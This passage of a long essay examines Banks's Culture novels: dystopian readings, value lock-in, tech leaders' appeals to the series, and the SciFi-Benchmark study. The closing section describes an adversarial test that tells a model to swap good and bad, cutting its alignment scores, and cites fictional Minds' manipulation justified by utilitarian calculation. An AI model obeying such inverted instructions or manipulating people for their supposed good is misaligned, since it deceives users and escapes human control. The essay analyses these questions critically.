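Some readers go further and see the Culture as a dystopia whose inhabitants don't realize they live in one. They argue that so many people from several species ought to vary far more than Banks's characters do. Gurgeh is supposed to be an oddity, yet he shares nearly all of the Culture's values, and plenty of people on Earth today are odder. Nobody raises an army of clones to follow a private creed, although the technology would allow it. They conclude that the Minds must be shaping the population, either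 with very subtle propaganda or, more probably, through its genes.

The Culture's language, Marain, is artificial, and Jacobs calls it an immensely powerful training in "correct" ideology. In *The Player of Games*, the drone that accompanies Gurgeh has instructions to expect trouble if he stops speaking Marain, because Culture people who spend too long in another language begin to think and behave differently, nearly always for the worse. Banks told Roberts that Marain was meant to be free of cultural bias but also to encourage rational and even humane thinking, so it was "not really culturally neutral at all".

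The genetic theory is mostly inference. Banks says nearly everyone in the Culture carries altered genes, but the alterations he lists affect health, pain, pleasure and intelligence, and he doesn't mention character. He somewhat encouraged the theory when he told Roberts that humans might have to destroy any genes for xenophobia before they could become like the Culture. Some of these readers also say that the Culture has no sociopaths of its own, but the essay mentions murderers, megalomaniacs and other antisocial people, a few of whom work for SC.

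Jacobs notes that the Minds run Orbitals with many billions of people without much trouble, but the Chelgrian war took them by surprise. He suspects that they predict people well mainly when those people speak the Culture's language and use its drugs. Contented people may also just be easier to predict than people with old grievances.

Manners probably shape the Culture's people more than genes do. By convention, each person has one child, and most people die after four centuries. Some instead choose immortality or go into storage to wake in a more interesting age. But people consider it bad manners to pretend that death isn't natural, and manners are about the closest thing the Culture has to laws. Readers who would like to live for thousands of years find the convention of dying appalling. Others reply that someone who has had enough after 400 years may be right, and that a society which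 overruled them would be less free.

Banks thought the Culture's people also influenced their society. Because they can change sex at will, more of them would choose whichever sex the Culture treated better, and the imbalance would reveal the unequal treatment. If most people chose to spend their time drugged, the Culture would know that something was wrong with ordinary life. This is an ingenious check that doesn't require a vote, but it wouldn't reveal whether people had learned to want whatever the Minds preferred.

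### Could the Culture change its values?

*Value lock-in* occurs when a society is permanently governed by one set of values that nobody can revise. The readers who see a dystopia think the Culture is locked into the values of its founding Minds. They point out that other superintelligences in the novels don't share the Culture's values, so intelligence alone can't explain the Minds' kindness. Culture Minds also drift from the Culture's values. Some, known as Eccentrics, only partly share its outlook, and others plot in *Excession*. These readers conclude that the Minds can't guarantee one another's values and must be keeping order through monitoring and superior force. A Mind with different aims would see that it would lose a fight, and would either behave or leave.

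The novels support the claim about drift, but the claim about force is a guess, and the essay contains a large counterexample to it. Before the war with the Idirans, the Culture's ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight, and the minority that voted against declared itself neutral. Millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals still belong to this Peace faction, and many of its people won't rejoin until the majority renounces the future use of force. Rulers who depended on force would be unlikely to let so much of their fleet leave just before a war.

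Values can lock in without force, though. If the Minds build successors that share their values, those values can last indefinitely, even while everyone votes freely on matters such as parkland. Banks writes that the Culture reached a rough steady state thousands of years ago and should stay in it for thousands of generations. Most of the changes he describes since then are fashions, such as living in virtual worlds or redesigning the body. Bigger questions seem to remain open. The Culture could *Sublime* (leave the physical universe), as the Gzilt do, but Banks told Roberts that it had decided against this "for a while at least", because leaving would be selfish while there was good to do.

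Some readers reply that any lasting society has to make some rules permanent, since one that let its members found a cult devoted to exterminating everybody else wouldn't survive for long. That seems to justify a permanent ban on extermination, but it less clearly justifies making the rule of the Minds permanent.

### Staying and leaving

When CNN asked Banks if he would like to live in the Culture, he said, "Good grief yes," in an exchange quoted in the blog post *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008). He called it "my secular heaven", but added that it was his personal utopia and that he hadn't surveyed anyone else. He was imagining a choice that people born in the Culture never get to make. Jacobs takes him at his word and describes the choice as a wager, in which Banks would give up the struggles of our world without knowing quite how the trade would turn out.

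The Culture's people can leave, however, and this is a real protection, since most tyrannies have tried to keep people in. But anyone who renounces the Culture loses access to its technology, presumably including most of its medicine. Contact also supervises their arrival in the new society to limit their advantage over the locals, and it may interfere later if it sees fit. The Peace faction got much better terms because it left with its ships and Orbitals, and so presumably with their Minds, but a person who objects to living under any Mind can't leave that way.

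Many of the Minds' defenders would find this objector foolish. They argue that humans left to themselves would soon produce someone who wanted to rule the rest, and that a Culture in which humans made the final decisions could never have beaten the Idirans. In a passage of *Look to Windward* that Horwich quotes in Strange Horizons, Banks similarly suggests that people may have handed so much over to the machines because "they didn't trust themselves" with such colossal powers. That decision may well have been wise, but the people who made it died thousands of years ago, and if their descendants ever voted to reverse it, they would have to rely on the Minds to carry out the result.

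## Who invokes the Culture when discussing the future of AI, and what for?

Banks called the Culture his secular heaven. Some people who run AI companies think something like it may be only a decade or so away, and they have cited his novels when explaining where their work might lead.

### What technology leaders have said

Elon Musk seems to bring up Banks more than anyone else in the industry. In June 2018 he wrote on Twitter that he was "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", a post Tobias Carroll quotes in Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025). When Time made Musk its Person of the Year in 2021, he explained that he didn't mean chaos, "but rather that you're not under anyone's thumb", as Tangermann reports in *Elon Musk Says That Politically, He’s a “Utopian Anarchist”*. Two of the uncrewed ships that Musk's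 rocket company, SpaceX, uses to land boosters at sea are named after Culture starships, *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*.

Musk described the future he expects in more detail to The Economist in July 2026. He said AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He expects robots to then make more than people can consume, so nobody will need money. Work will be optional, like growing your own vegetables to serve when friends come to dinner. The historian Niall Ferguson reports in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026) that Musk credited Banks with these ideas. In the same interview, summarized in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk predicted that humans will no longer be in control in ten years.

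Vice's *Why Are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Reading Utopian Sci-Fi* points out that the Culture looks a lot like the AI-run society Musk used to warn about. Even if the machines were as kind as the Minds, it is hard to see how people could lose control to them without being dominated.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses the Culture mainly as a picture of people and AI living together. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects his remarks. On DeepMind's podcast in 2020, he said that the series shows the universe "after humanity has built AI and co-exists with it". He has also called it the best picture of a future after AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can). In a July 2026 post quoted by Reece (2026), Hassabis asked what economic models would help everyone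 thrive in "a post-scarcity world", and what meaning and purpose would be. Banks wrote about the same questions, but "post-scarcity" is a common phrase and Hassabis may not have taken it from him.

Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when discussing a television adaptation of the Culture series, which Amazon later dropped.

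### Amodei's winning strategy

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, builds an argument on the Culture novel *The Player of Games* in the closing pages of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The essay describes how the world might look if powerful AI goes well, with most diseases defeated, billions of people out of poverty and democracy stronger. In a footnote, Amodei admits that using the novel breaks his own rule against bringing in science fiction, but says that the genre is one of the few sources of ambitious thought experiments about the future.

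In the novel, Gurgeh travels to the Empire of Azad, where a game decides who rules. The game is so complex that people's play tends to reflect their politics. Gurgeh beats the emperor, and Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy", even in a game designed by a ruthless society.

Amodei argues that decent values build on one another. Almost everyone agrees that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases. It is then hard to deny that other people's children deserve the same protection, and it makes sense to work together to provide it. Similarly, people who want attackers punished can easily come to want consistent punishments, which leads towards the rule of law. Amodei thinks destructive impulses often don't accumulate like this, so history tends, at least statistically, towards democracy and Enlightenment values, and AI could get us there sooner.

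The game in the novel is a poor test of this claim. Gurgeh is one of the best players in a civilization of trillions, and he practises with a ship's Mind on the way. He goes because a drone encouraged him to cheat at home and then blackmails him over it. The same drone accompanies him to Azad in disguise, on behalf of SC. Near the end, it reflects a shot meant for Gurgeh, the emperor dies, and the Empire then collapses. The Culture's way of playing wins on the board, but SC needs blackmail, a disguised agent and much better technology to turn this into a political victory.

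Banks also made the opponent easy to dislike. Ferguson finds the contrast between the Culture and its "Space Nazi" enemies cartoonish. This is unfair to the series as a whole, but it fits Azad well enough. Horová (2022), in *The State at Play*, finds a more complicated critique of empire and civilization in the novel, including their treatment of individuals.

*Use of Weapons* fits Amodei's argument much less well, because the Minds' decision that the Hegemonarchy should lose has nothing to do with which side has the better values.

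Amodei could still be right about history, because his explanation doesn't depend on Gurgeh's victory. But one of his intuitions is that people should have autonomy over their own lives, and SC regularly sacrifices that autonomy to the other intuitions. Small steps can also lead to SC: a war will kill children, we could prevent it, and the people concerned would resist if they knew what we were doing, so we had better not tell them. Someone who cares about those children may find each step reasonable, even though the people being helped end up with no say.

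The comparison also brings in the Culture's system of government. Amodei says that the Culture rests on principles "not unlike" his own, but he hopes for AI that protects democracy and equality under the law, while the Culture has no laws and leaves most of its governing to machines. Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, objects on his blog, Continuations, that he sees a longing to submit to gods in Amodei's essay, from its title to its talk of "transcendent beauty". He describes the Culture as a civilization ruled by benevolent machine gods. People there live in a kind of paradise but vaguely sense that something cleverer is playing with them.

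Some of Wenger's evidence is weak. He asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, whom it associated with "loving grace", and it replied Jesus Christ. We learn little about Amodei from this, because he took the phrase from a poem. But Wenger's warning that gods "once called, may be impossible to get rid of" is serious, and Amodei's claim that good values are a winning strategy doesn't answer it. Even if good values tend to win, people might be unable to remove a machine that turned out not to have them. Wenger also notices that the Scott Alexander post Amodei cites for the same thesis is a story, which means Amodei illustrates a claim about history with two works of fiction.

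Amodei sides with Banks on what people would do all day. He says that tasks don't become meaningless just because an AI could do them better, and that he can happily spend a day trying to improve at a video game. He is less sure about the economy. He mentions the possibility of an economy of AI systems that give humans resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding, with that judgment ultimately derived from human values. This sounds much like the relationship between humans and Minds in the Culture. He acknowledges that all such schemes could have serious problems.

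*The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay by Amodei, begins with a different piece of science fiction, in which a woman says she would ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence. Amodei expects a turbulent period that will test humanity, and doubts whether our institutions are mature enough for the power they will soon have. The ending of his earlier essay is mostly about what such a period might lead to.

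### The novels they name

*The Player of Games* is the favourite. Amodei, Zuckerberg and Hassabis have all singled it out, Hassabis along with *Consider Phlebas*. In 2019 Musk suggested reading *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* before *Excession*. *Use of Weapons* does not appear in any of these statements.

Some of them may have read *Use of Weapons*, but *The Player of Games* is an obvious book to recommend because it has a straightforward plot and a clear victory. Unlike *Use of Weapons*, it is also a comfortable book for admirers of the Culture. SC manipulates Gurgeh, but he gets home, and the regime it brings down is dreadful.

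### Does SC give them a licence?

Boucher and McAvan think the novels offer technology leaders much more than a pleasant picture. They begin with longtermism, the view that we should judge our actions largely by their effects on the far future, and cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital lives. About 10¹⁰ people are alive now, so by this count we make up one part in 10⁴⁸ of what matters.

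Boucher and McAvan then argue that AI companies promise something similar in two stages. Human-level AI will come first, bringing unemployment and upheaval, and superintelligence will follow, bringing abundance for everyone. The Culture makes the second stage look attractive, while SC makes the first look acceptable because it is a small elite that does wrong in secret so that good can follow. They compare SC to the German jurist Carl Schmitt's "state of exception", in which a ruler suspends the normal rules to meet an emergency.

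They take Banks's novels to be ironic and don't blame him for this view. They say a reader who misses the irony can come away believing that "manipulation is legitimate if the ends are 'good'". They claim that the books supply a ready-made justification, and say they aren't accusing executives of trying to turn fiction into fact.

In *Use of Weapons*, Sma openly states such a justification, but Boucher and McAvan don't quote any technology leader who uses it. The leaders they cite talk about abundance, coexistence with AI and books they enjoyed. None mentions SC or defends a particular harm by pointing to the novels. Someone who expects unlimited wealth might well take job losses less seriously, even without accepting Sma's justification.

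The arithmetic doesn't support the conclusion they suggest, either. If the future may hold 10⁵⁸ lives, the worst thing anyone could do is prevent that future, and longtermists such as Bostrom have used numbers like these to argue for more caution about AI.

Boucher and McAvan's boldest claim is that Musk sees himself as the superior intelligence in Banks's novel *Excession*, manipulating both AIs and right-wing politicians towards a goal that only he can see. They infer this from the name of his family office, Excession. In the novel, an object far more advanced than the Culture appears while some of the Minds scheme to trap an aggressive species called the Affront. A company name is very weak evidence for their claim, since people often name companies after things they like.

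They also mistake the names of two SpaceX landing ships, which come from *The Player of Games*, for rocket names from *Excession*. Their theory about Musk rests on *Excession*, and correcting the mistake removes one of the few other links between him and that novel. Their abstract lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who have declared a preference for Banks, but in the article itself they say only that commentators associate OpenAI with the Culture. They write that Amodei calls the Culture's values a winning strategy because AI cuts short competition and violence, but the reason he gives is the accumulation of small moral decisions.

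These slips don't invalidate the article's argument, but the article makes a better case that Banks's novels could be used to excuse reckless behaviour than that they have been.

### Why both sides like it

Other critics mostly accuse Musk of misunderstanding Banks. Literary Hub's essay calls him a "bad fan", a term from the television critic Emily Nussbaum. Carroll thinks this may be the charitable reading, and recalls that Banks destroyed his passport in protest at the invasion of Iraq. A teacher who has led at least ten class discussions of *The Player of Games* makes a similar complaint in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Apes do Read Banks, Elon, they Just Don’t Understand Him* (2025). Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, concedes that the Culture is the automated utopia Musk says he is building, but thinks Musk's social class prevents him from seeing what else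 it is.

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, defends Musk and Bezos against one such critic in *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here*. The piece also quotes Banks saying "I pretty much despise American libertarianism", so he would almost certainly have disliked the institute's politics.

Unlike the critics who call Musk a bad fan, Ferguson thinks Musk understands Banks and is wrong to believe him. He bets against a future whose prophet was a Scottish socialist, but this is more a joke than an argument, because Banks could have been wrong about politics and right about AI. Ferguson's better point is that the Culture depends on assumptions Banks never has to defend, above all that AI brings limitless abundance and that its priorities match those of humans and many other species. Musk can't use a novel that assumes both as evidence for either.

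In November 2026, the critic Paul Graham Raven announced in *cultural critique commencing* that he would reread all of Banks's science fiction to find out how left-wing fans and "market-fundamentalist titans of the tech world" can both admire the Culture. Raven, who says Banks was a huge influence on his decision to write, starts from Alan Jacobs's argument that the Culture is a liberal utopia and not an anarchist one. If Jacobs is right, both groups may like the Culture because they are closer to the liberal centre, and to each other, than they care to admit. Raven is setting aside Banks's own politics and relying only on the text.

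The theory fits Amodei well, since he openly hopes for liberal democracy, but it fits Musk less well, since he mostly talks about machines, abundance and being left alone. A simpler explanation is that the Culture appeals to socialists because it has no money or classes, and to executives because its technology worked. Raven has published only the introduction. *Use of Weapons* should be a good test, because it shows much of what he says readers must ignore to see the Culture as a model.

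### Using fiction to test machines

Writers on AI alignment more often criticize the Culture as a proposal. Yudkowsky objected to humans becoming minor characters, and *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a deliberate reading of the books against their author's intentions. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) instead uses science fiction to test AI models that might control robots.

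The researchers asked a language model to list books, films and television series in which an AI or robot makes an important decision. The list came to 824 works, including some nonfiction about AI. The model recalled each decision from memory, described the situation without the characters' names, and added better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. The model also wrote rules that would have prevented the bad decisions, and the researchers assembled these into "constitutions", lists of principles that go into a model's instructions.

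Three people then judged 264 answers to 51 questions, drawn from six works that include *The Terminator* and *WALL-E* but nothing by Banks. On the 189 answers where all the judges agreed, the fictional machines' decisions matched human preferences only 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them 79.4% of the time with no constitution and up to 95.8% with one. Part of the improvement may come from the wording of the question, since models were asked whether an answer was desirable when they had no constitution, but only whether it broke the rules when they had one.

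The researchers also told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. Its score without a constitution fell to 23.3%, but a constitution of 128 rules, about as long as a short novel, raised it to 92.3%. (The 95.8% came from a much shorter text, an amended version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which managed only 45% under this attack.)

Sermanet and colleagues think their results challenge the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If they were right, Banks would have less to explain, because very intelligent Minds would naturally tend to be sensible about people. But a model can recognize the answer that people want without caring about them. With the instructions swapped, the same model began to prefer most of the wrong answers though it was no less intelligent, which suggests the opposite conclusion.

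Special Circumstances would be an awkward subject for this test. When a language model sorted the reasons for bad decisions by fictional machines, it attributed 14.6% to "utilitarian calculation" and 14.8% to misunderstood orders. The Minds justify interfering with a utilitarian calculation, and Banks thought it was correct. Three judges might well disagree about whether Sma should have told Zakalwe to lose his war, and the main results exclude any answer on which the judges disagreed.
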